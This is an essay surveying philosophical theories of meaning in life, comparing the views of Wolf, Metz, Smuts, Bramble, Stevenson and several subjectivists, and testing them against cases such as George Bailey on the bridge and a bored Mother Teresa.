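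Some of the unclarity comes from Wolf's use of "independent" to mean two things. One is that the value isn't only value *for* the person, which excludes eating fine chocolates. The other is that the person's opinion doesn't decide whether there is any value. Wolf illustrates misjudged worth by imagining Bob Dylan's mother thinking that he was wasting his time with his guitar. We can fairly easily tell whether an activity benefits anyone else, but explaining what would have made Dylan's mother wrong is much harder.

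John Koethe, a poet and philosopher who also commented on the lectures, notices another ambiguity. A "project of worth" could be a worthwhile *kind* of project, such as painting, or one that succeeds. Gauguin left his family to paint, and Koethe, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, thinks we would judge this differently if Gauguin had turned out to have no talent. Wolf agrees that success matters but thinks people who fail have seldom achieved nothing worthwhile. A scientist who never discovers the protein she was looking for may still have trained students and contributed to research. She failed to discover the protein but did not fail at "doing scientific research", and she would have accepted both "trying to discover the protein" and "doing scientific research" as descriptions of her work.

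Koethe adds that ambitious artists can't tell from the inside whether they have achieved something important or only think so, and Wolf says they have to live with this uncertainty. If Koethe is right, even an honest and thoughtful artist is badly placed to report whether her life has the worth Wolf requires.

### Basketball and the bake sale

Wolf's fuller response to Arpaly and Haidt is that worth can develop around an activity that has none to begin with. There is presumably nothing valuable about one group trying to throw a ball through a hoop while another tries to stop them, but basketball gives people a chance to develop skill and virtue and to form friendships. She says much the same about crosswords. For some people they are only a harmless daily pleasure, but Will Shortz, the crossword editor of the *New York Times*, designed his own college degree in puzzles and made a career of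 them. So Wolf can call the crossword lover's days meaningless only if his puzzles lead to nothing of this kind.

Serio (2020), in *If Goldfish Give Us Meaning in Life, What's Next?*, argues that this is a new and worse theory. Originally, the thing a person loved had to have worth, but now it seems to be enough if the activities and relationships around it do. If friendship and skill can make up for an object with no value, they might also make up for one with negative value. Serio imagines Nazis who hold a bake sale to pay for their annual night of vandalism. They enjoy one another's company and are passionately involved. If the good outweighs the bad, the revised theory implies that the bake sale adds meaning to their lives. Wolf doesn't want that result, since she says that a child molester can't get meaning from molesting children, whatever he thinks or feels about it.

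Serio considers the reply that values don't simply add up. Gravy improves chips but ruins ice cream, and friendship might likewise make a bad cause worse. He grants that this would deal with the Nazi case but thinks milder cases would remain, such as a farmer who spends his life slaughtering cattle to feed his family, if we suppose for the sake of argument that slaughtering cattle is a harm.

Wolf could also reply with the point that defeats the bipartite view, by asking what the bakers love. If they love the cause, the worth of their friendships is as irrelevant as the neighbor's relief was in the smoker's case. If they love one another's company, the friendships may add some meaning to their lives, but the vandalism adds none. This result is less shocking than Serio's, though some people will still find it too generous. The reply is harder to apply to people who love both the comradeship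 and the cause and couldn't separate the two.

### Fulfillment or valuing?

The subjective half of Wolf's theory also has critics. Robert Adams, the fourth commentator, describes Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to assassinate Hitler on July 20, 1944. The plot failed, and he died as a result. Someone who spoke to him that evening thought he looked "indescribably sad". Adams thinks Stauffenberg's life was nonetheless extremely meaningful, and wonders why Wolf requires fulfillment rather than just love.

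Wolf concedes much of this. She accepts that "fulfillment" wrongly suggests success and feeling good, and says that a range of attitudes will do. But she doesn't think that love is always enough. A housewife may love her husband and children and still feel empty and trapped by her daily work. She might well say that her life lacked meaning, even though it didn't lack love.

Daan Evers and Gerlinde Emma van Smeden, who defend another hybrid theory, offer a different solution. Partridge reports that they think Wolf's subjective condition is too strong and would instead require that the person *value* what she is doing. This helps with Stauffenberg, who could value his attempt and still feel terrible. Hybrid theorists can give the same answer to critics who describe miserable people doing splendid work.

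The housewife is a harder case for this proposal, since she may sincerely believe that raising her children is valuable. If valuing is only a belief, she meets the condition, and the proposal can't explain what Wolf thinks she lacks. So valuing would have to be more than a belief, but it can't require enjoyment, or Stauffenberg would become a problem again. In a footnote, Wolf calls promising a suggestion by the philosopher Anabella Zagura that valuing is a commitment to *seeing* something as valuable. It isn't obvious that the housewife lacks that commitment either. In any case, a condition of valuing would be further from felt meaning than Wolf's condition of fulfillment, since even the depressed doctor could satisfy it.

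## What makes a pursuit worthwhile on Metz's account?

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has tried to supply the account of worth that Wolf lacks. According to Meseroll's (2016) review of Metz's book *Meaning in Life* (2013), he became interested in the subject as a graduate student, after a talk by Wolf in 1997. His fundamentality theory holds that a person's life gains meaning as she uses her reason in ways that are positively oriented toward fundamental conditions of human existence, those largely responsible for many other conditions.

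Metz uses some of these words broadly. As Goetz (2014) explains in *Meaning in Life*, a review of the same book, "reason" covers thinking, deciding, and the emotions and desires that respond to a person's judgments, such as joy at a loved one's success. A positive orientation includes producing, protecting, revealing or respecting something. A fundamental condition is more than a necessary one. For people to do anything, an asteroid must not have wiped them out, but the absence of an asteroid doesn't cause or explain much of what they do.

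### Why not just say "valuable"?

In *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, Metz (2011) asked what moral achievement, intellectual discovery and artistic creation have in common when they give a life great meaning. He wanted to know what makes them highly valuable. He thought that merely saying they are valuable would not help, because calling a life meaningful is already a way of calling it valuable.

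Metz also sets aside answers that appeal to God or to long-run consequences. We are much surer that rescuing thousands of Jewish children from the Warsaw Ghetto gives a life great meaning than we are that God exists or that the rescue will have excellent results centuries from now. Metz concludes that we can't coherently base great meaning on either. That conclusion is hasty, since people were sure the sun shone long before they knew why. But the argument does give him a reason to look for an explanation closer to the achievements themselves.

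Metz worked through seven existing proposals. In one, Richard Taylor gave up his earlier view of Sisyphus and argued that a meaningful life is a creative one. This explains why retyping *The Brothers Karamazov* wouldn't give a life great meaning, but not why Mother Teresa's life, at least as popularly imagined, was meaningful, since there is nothing original about changing bandages and cleaning bedpans.

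Metz thought more highly of the philosopher Alan Gewirth's idea that great meaning comes from using reason to achieve things people would value from a universal standpoint. Caring for the sick would qualify, but so might helping people get their toenails trimmed or writing a novella about dust, since nearly everyone has toenails and lives with dust. Gewirth could reply that people wouldn't value these things *strongly*, but then Metz wants to know why not. He suspects the reason lies in the things themselves, and fundamentality is his attempt to identify it.

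### Mandela, Einstein, Picasso and toenails

Much of how a person's life goes depends on her ability to make her own decisions. Apartheid restricted that ability for most South Africans. By helping to end apartheid, Nelson Mandela supported something fundamental in many people's lives.

Albert Einstein studied space, time and gravity, which explain much else in the physical world. Metz contrasts Einstein's work with a theory about which personal ads attract the most replies, a theory that would explain little else. Knowing a deep truth isn't enough for great meaning, because someone can memorize E = mc² without understanding what it explains, and so without using her reason in a substantial way.

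Pablo Picasso's *Guernica* is about war and death, which shape much of the rest of human experience. Breathing is necessary for all of that experience but explains little of what it is like, so a novel about breathing would probably not be great. The artist must also reveal something about the subject, which a war film full of clichés doesn't do.

Suppose a man spends his life trimming other people's toenails. He may be careful and kind, and he provides something that nearly everyone needs. On Metz's theory, his work still adds little meaning to his life, because trimmed toenails have almost no effect on what else people do. The work of a podiatrist who saves diabetic patients from losing a foot adds more, because being able to walk affects many of a person's choices. One attraction of the theory is that we can often find out how much depends on something without first agreeing on what objective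 value is.

Crosswords are a less clear case. In *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value*, Metz (2014) holds that sophisticated reasoning by itself adds some meaning to a life, and that directing it toward something fundamental adds more. In *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism*, Metz (2015) also thinks a chess grandmaster could reasonably consider her life meaningful for having mastered the game. So on Metz's account, the man who does crosswords all day may gain a little meaning from them if they are hard enough.

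### From great lives to ordinary ones

The 2011 article was only about great meaning, of the sort that might merit a Nobel Prize, and Metz hoped to work down to ordinary lives later. The 2013 book offers a more general theory. Kershnar (2014), in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, quotes the full principle, which comes roughly to this. A life has more meaning the more the person:

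1. uses her reason, without violating moral limits on degrading people;
2. directs it positively toward fundamental conditions, or negatively toward whatever threatens them;
3. has a life story, preferably an original one, in which the bad parts lead to better parts toward the end.

A person can also lose meaning by opposing fundamental conditions, as when she tortures people for fun.

Metz has since stressed that a condition can be fundamental to one person's life without being fundamental to humanity's. A woman's character is responsible for much of the course of her life, so someone who loves her for her character, and acts on that love, can gain meaning from it. Someone attracted only to her looks would not. By the same reasoning, the woman who cares for her ailing friend can gain meaning even if she does nothing for humanity. Mandela put his country before his family, but Metz thinks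 that someone who could do little for humanity and a lot for a spouse might have more reason to choose the spouse.

In the book, Metz called his theory "now the one to beat", a remark that Tartaglia (2015) quotes in *Metz's Quest for the Holy Grail* before questioning the whole project. In *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Metz and Seachris, 2024), a book-length debate with Joshua Seachris, Metz's opening statement argues that life can have meaning without God or a soul. He had already allowed that loving God would add meaning to a life if God existed. Seachris argues that a meaningful life must have enough of three things: mattering, purpose and making sense. Psychologists divide felt meaning into the same three parts, but Seachris is describing what a life must have, not only how it must feel. Chukhrai (2025), in a Ukrainian review of the debate, found no fundamentally new positions in it,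 so the main changes to Metz's theory came earlier.

### The bored Mother Teresa

Metz agrees with Wolf that meaning depends on worth, but he rejects her fitting fulfillment view, which also requires the person to love the worthy thing. Meseroll reports three objections.

One of Metz's objections to Wolf is that people can find meaning in negative attitudes toward things like injustice, sickness and poverty. A campaigner may be driven more by anger than by attraction. Wolf has a fairly good reply, because people who hate injustice usually care about its victims, and her broad notion of love covers that. To avoid this reply, Metz would need an example of someone who hates injustice but doesn't care about anyone who suffers it, and it is less obvious that such a person's hatred would add meaning to his life.

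The second objection, which relies on the case of a bored and alienated Mother Teresa, is more serious. She would have helped just as many people, and it is hard to believe that her life would have had no meaning at all. Metz concludes that meaning doesn't require attraction.

Metz thinks that enjoying a pursuit adds some meaning. He counts emotions that respond to judgment as part of a person's rational nature, so a Mother Teresa who loved her patients would direct both her feelings and her will toward them. Good cheer that came only from strong coffee presumably wouldn't count. But Metz also says that caring for the sick on such a scale takes great strength of will, partly because one has to overcome constant boredom. If so, a bored Mother Teresa may use more willpower than a contented one, and it isn't clear that her life has less meaning overall. Meseroll doubts that enjoyment would add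 any meaning, and suggests that it might make her life more meaningful *for her* without making it more meaningful.

Metz's last complaint is that Wolf's "objective attractiveness" is vague. He is right, but his own term "fundamental" is vague too. In 2011 Metz hadn't decided whether a fundamental condition has to cause many others or only explain them, and in the book he allows both.

### Is fundamentality the right test?

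In *Conceptualizing great meaning in life*, Landau (2013) thinks the 2011 theory is probably the best of its kind, but argues that it includes too much and leaves too much out. It seems to include someone with little talent for physics who struggles harder to understand relativity than Einstein did to discover it. Metz had considered requiring an advance on what came before, but Landau objects that this would exclude a scientist who diverted an asteroid from the Earth. She would only stop things from getting worse, yet her life would surely be highly meaningful. The 2013 principle can account for her case because it counts opposing threats, but it still doesn't explain why discovering relativity gives a life so much more meaning than understanding it.

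Landau thinks Metz's theory fails to count the real Mother Teresa's work as meaningful. When she saved people from starving, she made it possible for them to love and learn, but she didn't cause or explain their doing so. She seems to have supplied only a necessary condition. But if supplying a necessary condition is enough, the theory must also count the work of the power company employees who keep a physics laboratory running.

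Metz (2014), in *Fundamental conditions of human existence as the ground of life's meaning*, defended the theory against Landau. He had already given part of an answer in 2011, when he argued that hunger and pain stunt people's ability to choose. That ability is responsible for much of a person's life, even if food is only necessary for it, so Mother Teresa was protecting something fundamental. But so was Calcutta's chief of police, another of Landau's examples, whose work also let many people live and choose. Metz could say the police chief was less devoted, or he could accept, without absurdity, that keeping order in a huge city gives a life more meaning than we tend to notice.

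Kukita (2015), in *Review of Thaddeus Metz's Meaning in Life*, tests Metz's claim that great art is about fundamental conditions. Bashō's most famous haiku is about the sound of a frog jumping into an old pond, and another is about fleas, lice and a horse urinating near his pillow. Kukita argues that if these are great art, then either great art doesn't have to be about fundamental conditions, or the idea of a fundamental condition is more arbitrary than Metz thought.

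Metz would rather say that the poems are about fundamental conditions. He thinks the frog may lead readers to reflect on change or on being absorbed by nature, and the horse may convey poverty, irritation and loneliness. If that reads too much into them, he would fall back on saying that great art is *characteristically* about something fundamental. But if a frog can stand for change, dust can stand for death (T. S. Eliot wrote of "fear in a handful of dust"), and Metz can no longer dismiss the novella about dust because of its subject. The fallback is weaker still. Metz rejected the philosopher Neil Levy's theory partly because a feature can accompany great meaning without explaining it, and a feature that only usually accompanies great art explains even less.

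### Is meaning a separate good?

Kershnar doubts that Metz has found a distinct kind of value. Philosophers already recognize goods such as knowledge, virtue and contact with reality, which are supposed to make a person's life go better whether or not she wants or enjoys them. If meaning is one or more of these goods, Metz's theory has to compete with existing theories of them, and if it is something else, Kershnar finds it hard to see what.

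Metz replies that people can gain meaning by giving such goods up. A professor might volunteer to be head of department and sit through dull meetings so that his colleagues can do better things. Someone might give up her seat in a lifeboat, which is meaningful but hardly a way for her to flourish. Metz adds that meaning can be worth dying for, while well-being only gives us a reason to go on living.

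Kershnar could answer that the woman in the lifeboat gains virtue but loses everything else. Her case shows that meaning isn't the total of these goods, but it could still be one of them. Van Gogh's posthumous success is a better example for Metz, since it can't have made him any wiser or more virtuous. But Kershnar doubts that a life can gain meaning after it is over, partly because he can't see when the gain would occur.

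Kershnar also thinks Metz overvalues the intellect. He compares a peasant woman, who accepts what her rabbi tells her and whose life is full of love, laughter and tradition, with her great-granddaughter, a Harvard philosopher and superb violinist who has much less of all three. Kershnar thinks the peasant's life is more meaningful. Metz isn't sure, but he denies that his theory leaves her out. He says that to love someone is to imagine what it is like to be that person, to act for their sake and to take pride in what they do, all of which takes intelligence. This describes love well, but it stretches the meaning of "reason" a long way, as Kershnar had warned.

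### What could a person report about herself?

Metz thinks a woman digging a ditch to help her village is doing something more meaningful if the ditch is likely to benefit the village than if it has no chance, and more meaningful still if it does benefit the village. She can tell a researcher how hard she is working, whether she is bored and whom she means to help, and she will usually be right. But she may be wrong about whether the ditch will work. A flood two years later could show that it was useless, even if all her answers about herself were true.

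A scientist can be mistaken about whether she has found a deep cause or a coincidence. In the part of Metz's theory about life stories, it matters whether a failure leads to something better, but nobody can yet report whether this year's failure will do so in ten years. Metz also thinks that a person's thoughts give her life less meaning, or none, if a mad scientist is controlling them, and she might have no way to tell.

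Kukita objects to anyone else judging how meaningful his life is. If Metz is right, Kukita could be mistaken about it, and could rate it too low as well as too high. Metz says that a person needn't think about meaning to have it, and that people often regard times when they forgot themselves as the most meaningful. The bored Mother Teresa might sincerely give low answers to every question about the presence of meaning. She would be right about how her life felt, but it would still have had more meaning than she reported.

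## Can a life be meaningful if the person never feels it?

The bored Mother Teresa at least knows that she is caring for the sick and intends to. Smuts (2013), in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, argues that a person's life is meaningful to the extent that she causes good. She doesn't have to know about this good, intend it or find it fulfilling, and it doesn't matter if the same good would have come about without her.

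In *Utilitarianism and the meaning of life*, Metz (2003) had already examined the similar, utilitarian view that a person's existence is significant just insofar as she makes others better off. He proposed a broadly Kantian theory to avoid the main objections to it. In *Meaning in Consequences*, Wells (2015) answered Metz's criticisms of such theories with tools that consequentialists had developed for morality. Smuts's version is broader than the utilitarian one because he counts achievement, beauty and moral worth as goods alongside well-being, but he has no formula for weighing them against one another.

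### George Bailey on the bridge

Smuts takes his main example from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946). George Bailey has spent his adult life running his family's small-town savings and loan. When the business is about to collapse, he decides that his life has been worthless and thinks of killing himself. An angel then shows him Pottersville, the much nastier town that would have existed if he had never been born, and George sees that he was wrong about his life.

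If fulfillment were all there is to meaning, George couldn't have been wrong to think his life meaningless, because finding it meaningless would have made it so. Smuts concludes that this kind of subjectivism is false. He then imagines the story without the angel, where George dies in despair and never learns how much he did for the town. Smuts thinks George's life would still have been high in meaning, minus whatever meaning the harm of his suicide took away. If so, fulfillment isn't necessary for meaning, and Wolf's hybrid theory is false too. Smuts adds that whatever attitude a hybrid theorist requires, we can imagine someone who lacks it and still has a meaningful life.

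The argument works well against anyone who requires a person to feel fulfilled or to think well of her life. But George never stopped caring, even when he despaired. He loved his family, and he had given up college and travel to keep the business open because he thought the town needed it. A theorist who requires only love or valuing can therefore agree with everything Smuts says about George. To refute that theorist, Smuts needs a man who did as much good as George but cared about none of it, and it is much less obvious that this man's life was meaningful.

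Smuts also appeals to how people talk. Someone who says "My life is insignificant" is mainly complaining that her life lacks a certain value. Her dissatisfaction comes from that belief, and what matters to her is whether it is true. But people also say such things mainly to express dissatisfaction. Wolf's trapped housewife may say that her life lacks meaning without doubting that her children matter. Smuts doesn't regard the point about language as decisive.

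### Whose good counts?

Bramble (2015), in *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life*, defends an account with two parts. A person's life is meaningful at a particular time if and only if her surviving at that time would be good in some way. Her life as a whole was meaningful if and only if the world was, or will be, better in some way because she existed. By the first part, George's life is meaningful even as he stands on the bridge thinking of ending it, because his survival would be good for his family and his customers. Only good that would actually result counts, so if a millionaire would never give any of his spare money to Oxfam, the fact that he could adds nothing to the meaning of his life.

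Bramble's "in some way" is broad enough to include things that are good only because the person happens to be interested in them, as Stevenson explains in *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*. Bramble imagines a botanist who is shipwrecked alone on a desert island and is overjoyed because she can now spend her time studying its plants. She no longer does anyone else any good, but Bramble is tempted to say that her life is far more meaningful than before. By the same reasoning, the crossword lover's life could be meaningful today if he has more puzzles to look forward to. Bramble thinks that nearly every human life is meaningful, so his two conditions do little to distinguish George from anyone else.

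In his thesis *Consequentialism, Welfarism, and Meaning in Life*, Stevenson (2024) takes a much stricter view, that a life gains meaning only insofar as it promotes or protects the well-being of *others*. He borrows an example from Metz to show why a person's own well-being shouldn't count. A mother gives her food to her young son, although it would do her slightly more good than it would do him. If her own well-being counted equally, she would have gained more meaning by eating the food herself, which is hard to believe.

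This exposes a problem for Smuts, who says that a happy life of trivial amusements isn't very meaningful but also thinks that benefiting oneself is objectively good. If the man with the amusements causes himself a great deal of good, it is unclear why his life isn't very meaningful. Stevenson can easily explain why it isn't, since none of the good goes to anyone else.

But one of Stevenson's own examples shows a drawback of his restriction. Jaeger Hans Bozart is an imaginary contemporary of Mozart who happens to write exactly the same music. Nobody ever hears it, and the scores are burned. Stevenson thinks that Bozart's life may have been well worth living but was meaningless, because it had no impact on others. Smuts can say that Bozart achieved something difficult and beautiful, and that this gave his life meaning even without an audience. Readers who agree with Smuts about Bozart will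 also doubt Stevenson's claim that discovering relativity gave Einstein's life meaning only insofar as the knowledge benefited other people.

### Feeling, knowing and intending

A person can do good without feeling fulfilled, without knowing she has done it, or without intending it, and philosophers' examples often combine two or more of these conditions. On the bridge, George feels no fulfillment and no longer recognizes the good he has done, but he intended most of it. His case is therefore evidence that meaning requires neither fulfillment nor knowledge, but it doesn't show whether meaning requires intention.

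The film contains a better test of whether meaning requires intention. As a boy, George pulls his brother Harry out of icy water. Harry grows up to be a navy pilot and saves a transport ship full of soldiers. George meant to save Harry, but he can't have meant to save the soldiers. Smuts's theory allows both rescues to add meaning to George's life, while a theorist who requires intention could count only Harry's rescue.

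The Philosophers' Magazine's *Giving your life meaning* defends the view that a person's life gains meaning insofar as she achieves the aims to which she freely and competently devotes it. This requires both intention and success.

| | Must she feel fulfilled? | Must she know what good she has done? | Must she intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Yes, or have a similar attitude | She must see her project as worthwhile, but she may be unsure how it turned out | Largely, since she must act out of love for it |
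| Metz | No, but enjoyment can add meaning | No | Largely, since she must direct her reason toward it |
| The Philosophers' Magazine | No | No | Yes |
| Smuts | No | No | No, but intended good can count for more |
| Bramble | No | No | No |
| Stevenson | No | No | No |

### Vultures, smoke and an inept villain

Wolf describes a marijuana smoker and a version of Sisyphus whose stone protects a village by scaring away vultures. Both do good without knowing or intending it, and Wolf denies that this good adds meaning to their lives.

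Smuts disagrees. If the vultures would have spread disease or carried off children, rolling the stone does a lot of good, and he sees no reason why it wouldn't add meaning to Sisyphus's life. He makes this easier to accept in two ways. First, because Sisyphus doesn't intend to protect anyone, his work lacks the value of an achievement, so someone who set out to defend the village could gain more meaning by doing so. Second, a meaningful life may not be worth living, and Smuts suspects that Sisyphus, shown this life in advance, would choose not to be born. The same reasoning can apply to the smoker, but he relieves only one person's pain, a much smaller good that adds much less meaning.

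Smuts also thinks that Sisyphus could take some comfort in learning about the village. That is plausible, but Wolf can accept it. Once Sisyphus knows about the villagers and cares about them, he has a new reason to love his work. The two philosophers disagree about whether the news would *make* his life meaningful or only reveal that it already was. "Reveal" is clearly the better word for George, but less clearly for Sisyphus, whose only connection with the villagers until then was causal.

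In an example from Frankl, researchers puncture an ape again and again to produce a serum, and the ape can't understand why. Smuts thinks the ape's life is meaningful because the serum saves hundreds of people. But the ape doesn't do anything, and most objectivists think that meaning depends on exercising agency in some way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. And if being useful is enough, it is hard to see why the life of a Pacific yew isn't meaningful too, since its bark yields a cancer drug. Smuts could restrict meaning to creatures with minds, but he would then have to explain why having a mind matters if meaning doesn't depend on anything in it.

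Perhaps those who deny that Sisyphus's life is meaningful have something else in mind. Stevenson treats fulfillment and purpose as separate values that people mistake for meaning. He also discusses the philosopher Joshua Thomas, who thinks "meaningful" can refer to either a life's significance or its purposefulness. For Thomas, Sisyphus's life could be meaningful in the sense of being significant because of the village, even if it lacked purposefulness. These distinctions may well explain why people disagree about the example. But Wolf could likewise say that George's life would have been *important* without the angel, and that Smuts mistakes importance for meaning. Since both sides can relabel each other's examples, doing so doesn't show who is right.

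The most awkward case of an accidental benefactor is a man who tries all his life to hurt people and destroy beautiful things, but is so inept that he keeps doing good. Smuts replies that the man's actions are still morally hideous, and that this may outweigh the good they do. But Smuts thinks that if the man accidentally saved millions of people by helping someone assassinate a genocidal tyrant, we should say that he lived a meaningful life by accident. Stevenson (2024), in *Lucky Idiots and Incompetent Villains*, also rejects what he calls the anti-luck constraint, the idea that a result due mainly to luck adds no meaning to a life.

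Some of the resistance to Smuts's view probably comes from linking meaning with admiration. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone takes an ax from a madman, but only because he wants to steal it. Many people withdraw the credit they had given him when they learn his motive. Smuts can agree that the thief deserves no admiration and still say that the lives he saved count toward the meaning of his own. That is consistent, but philosophers often explain meaning partly in terms of what merits admiration, and those who do will find it strange to separate the two so completely.

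### Distant effects, and good that would have happened anyway

Almost everything a person does has effects long afterward and far away. Alexander Fleming's great-grandparents helped bring about penicillin by having children, but this hardly seems to have made their lives more meaningful. Smuts acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote, where he is reluctant to say that the act that led to his birth caused him to stub his toe that morning. He thinks his theory will need a narrower notion of cause, but he doesn't supply one.

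A limit on which effects count is harder to supply than Smuts suggests. The obvious solution is to count only effects that the person intended or could foresee, but Smuts has ruled out intention, and requiring foresight would exclude Sisyphus's villagers. He might instead stop counting where other people's free choices take over. That would solve the problem of Fleming's great-grandparents, but it would also exclude the soldiers whom Harry saved and much of what a good teacher accomplishes through her students. Smuts insists that teaching gives a life meaning mainly through what students learn, so he can't easily accept this limit.

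Nozick's results machine raises a related worry. Pressing its button produces any result a person could have produced. Smuts doubts that the person who presses it is responsible for the result in the relevant sense, and points out that pressing a button is not an achievement. He would count it as one if she had to make a long and dangerous journey to reach the button.

Smuts is more persuasive about good that would have happened anyway. Suppose the angel had shown George a happier town, in which his wife had married a more cheerful man and his mother had a different son who became rich and invested in the town. George's life would then lack a kind of meaning described by the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, which a life has only if the universe is better than it would have been without that life. Smuts replies that what someone causes doesn't depend on who was waiting to replace him. If a second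 gunman stands ready to shoot in case the first doesn't, the first still kills the victim. Likewise, a surgeon who operates successfully saves the patient even if an equally good surgeon was free that day.

Smuts also supposes that another Nazi leader would have carried out the same genocide without Hitler, so that the only difference Hitler made might have been one hot meal he gave to a hungry child. The world would then be slightly better because he existed, and his life would count as meaningful, which is absurd. Bramble's condition for whole lives seems to involve this kind of comparison, so he needs to answer the example too. But Smuts goes too far in saying that people who worry about the difference they make are mistaken. A student choosing between medicine and a neglected area of research has good reason to ask who would do each job if she didn't, even if the answer doesn't affect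 how meaningful her life will be.

### Scores on the bridge and after death

If a psychologist had given George the presence scale on the bridge, he would probably have scored close to the minimum of 5. By the end of the film, when his neighbors have crowded into his house to save him from ruin, he might have scored 35. On Smuts's account, the meaning of his life had hardly changed, because the good he had done was almost the same. He would have reported his feelings accurately both times, but the low score would have been at least as misleading about his life as the timesheet clerk's high score is about the clerk's.

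Better self-knowledge wouldn't solve this problem. A nurse may know exactly how she feels about her work and what she meant to do, but on Smuts's view she would also need to know what happened to her patients after they went home. Sisyphus lacks that kind of knowledge because he can't see the village.

Some of the relevant effects of a life may come only after the person has died. Bramble explicitly allows for this, since he counts a life as meaningful if the world *will be* better for it. Smuts and Stevenson can allow for it too. Kershnar couldn't see when a dead person's life would gain the extra meaning. But a man can become a grandfather after his death without anything happening to him at the time. If meaning depends on what a person causes, it can depend on later events in the same way. Some of those events may be bad. Bramble wonders whether we would still think Einstein's life meaningful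 if his ideas did more harm than good by making nuclear weapons possible.

Before Franz Kafka died in 1924, he asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts. Brod refused, and published *The Trial* in 1925. If its readers have added to the meaning of Kafka's life, they have done so against his instructions, and he could not have taken them into account in any report about himself.

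## Could felt meaning be all there is?

Richard Taylor, who imagined the gods making Sisyphus love his stone, thought that nothing people do has lasting results. Kafka's books may have readers for centuries, but eventually they will have none. A woman might spend forty years building up a bakery that closes soon after she dies, and her grandchildren might start businesses that also close. As Drew Chastain summarizes Taylor's argument in a chapter of *Philosophy and Meaning in Life Vol.3* (Morioka, 2021), all human and animal life resembles Sisyphus's labor, an endless repetition that leads nowhere, so if meaning had to come from results, no life would have any. Taylor concluded that meaning comes from within, from wanting to do what one is doing.

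Taylor's argument skips steps. A dentist who stops a toothache has done something worthwhile, even though she and her patient will both be dead in a hundred years. And if nothing anyone does has worth, perhaps no life is meaningful. Taylor needs a further reason to think that wanting something can make up for its pointlessness. According to Chastain, he later abandoned the view and came to think that only geniuses have meaningful lives, which would exclude the contented Sisyphus.

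Other subjectivists have offered better reasons, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. A meaningful life seems to be an authentic one, in which a person is true to what she cares about. Meaning often comes from losing oneself in an activity. Meaning also gives a particular person a reason to get out of bed in the morning, which a fact about the universe might fail to do. These points count against pure objectivism, but a hybrid theorist can accept them, because they suggest only that some attitude is necessary for meaning, not that it is sufficient.

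Chastain comes closer to showing that. He accepts that some things have more objective value than others, but thinks a judgment about meaning would be "profoundly unhelpful" to a person if it didn't lead her to *experience* meaning. In his view, people want a sense of connection with the world, with others and with themselves, which an old friend or a familiar place can provide without serving any goal. He is probably right that someone who feels empty and adrift wants the feeling to change. But the lonely inventor also wants her machine to work, and she wouldn't find it unhelpful to learn that it can't.

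### Which state of mind?

In *Meaning in Life and the Metaphysics of Value*, Evers (2017) describes subjectivists as basing meaning on satisfied desires or on feelings of fulfillment. These are quite different, since a man's desire for his daughter to be safe can be satisfied without his knowing it, and he can feel fulfilled while she is in danger. Several leading subjectivists rely on states that aren't feelings.

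Michael Hauskeller's view is the closest to what people report on a questionnaire. In *Meaning in Life* (2025), he argues that we can find meaning only in how we experience living our lives. In his view, a person who feels that her life is meaningful can't be wrong about it, whereas a belief can seem true and be false. He concludes that many people live meaningful lives, regardless of what they have accomplished.

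Harry Frankfurt held that a life is meaningful exactly to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. Like Wolf, he thought that "reasons of love" are essential to meaningful lives, but he rejected her requirement that what we love be worthy of it. He understood love mainly as a condition of the will, so a father who gets up for a crying baby at three in the morning may feel only tiredness and still love the baby.

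In *A Subjectivist Account of Life's Meaning* (2017), Frans Svensson argues that the desires that count toward meaning are categorical ones. Someone who wants a good lunch tomorrow usually wants it on the assumption that she will be alive then. A categorical desire, such as a wish to see her children grow up, gives her a reason to be alive. It is part of her identity, and she wants its object for its own sake.

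According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cheshire Calhoun instead requires the person to judge that she has good reason to value something highly for its own sake. The person could presumably make that judgment while feeling no enthusiasm for anything.

In a more elaborate account, *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, Parmer (2021) distinguishes *feeling* fulfilled from *being* fulfilled, much as feeling afraid differs from being in danger. A person is fulfilled by something if she cares about it and does what her caring disposes her to do. If she cares about a friend, for example, she worries about his troubles, notices when he is uncomfortable and is inclined to help. Her caring deepens as these responses grow stronger and becomes richer as they grow more varied.

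But Parmer doesn't think that being fulfilled is necessary either. He imagines Sophie, who fell in love with philosophy after reading Nietzsche and Kierkegaard, and who finds after years of archives and turgid prose that it leaves her cold. She resolves to keep going for a while because it mattered to her so much for so long. Parmer thinks that her life is more meaningful for her than if she had quit, even if a truck kills her before her interest returns. (Readers who have watched a friend persist in an unhappy doctorate may be less sure.) So he locates meaning in the process of *becoming* more fulfilled. Someone becomes more fulfilled by a thing, in the relevant sense, when:

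1. she aims to do certain activities well;
2. doing them well is at least part of what it is to benefit that thing, and not merely a cause of some later benefit;
3. doing them well requires her to care about it more deeply and richly than she has so far, or to do more of those activities.

What a person cares about can be someone else or a practice. Philosophy fares better when people do it well, and a friend fares better when someone spends time with him and talks through his troubles. She doesn't need to aim at her own fulfillment or ever reach it. Parmer counts as a subjectivist because he doesn't require what she cares about to have objective value, although he leaves open whether such value can also give a life meaning.

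### Hairs, spitting and worse

Objectivists test these theories on people with pointless passions. Charles Taylor (not Richard) gave the example of maintaining exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head. Wolf's example is long-distance spitting, and Erik Wielenberg's is a man who loves eating excrement. Any of these people could want to do what he is doing, love it, and judge that he has good reason to value it.

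The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Svensson and Raymond Belliotti as subjectivists who accept that such lives can be meaningful. Svensson makes this easier to accept by refining the attitude that gives a life meaning. His hair-keeper would need more than an odd hobby, because the number of his hairs would have to be part of who he is and a reason for him to stay alive. Such a person is hard to imagine in any detail, so we should be cautious about judgments that depend on imagining him. Still, a theory that makes attitudes sufficient for meaning has to count his life as meaningful, and many people will think he has spent it on nothing worthwhile.

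The philosopher David Wiggins helps explain a difficulty with Calhoun's refinement. He argued that the will itself "craves objective reasons", and often couldn't go forward without thinking it had them. If the hair-keeper only has to *believe* that his reasons are good, Calhoun's requirement excludes hardly anyone with a serious passion. If the reasons must actually be good, then something besides his attitudes determines whether his life is meaningful. Calhoun can accept the first option, but then she has to count the hair-keeper's life as meaningful.

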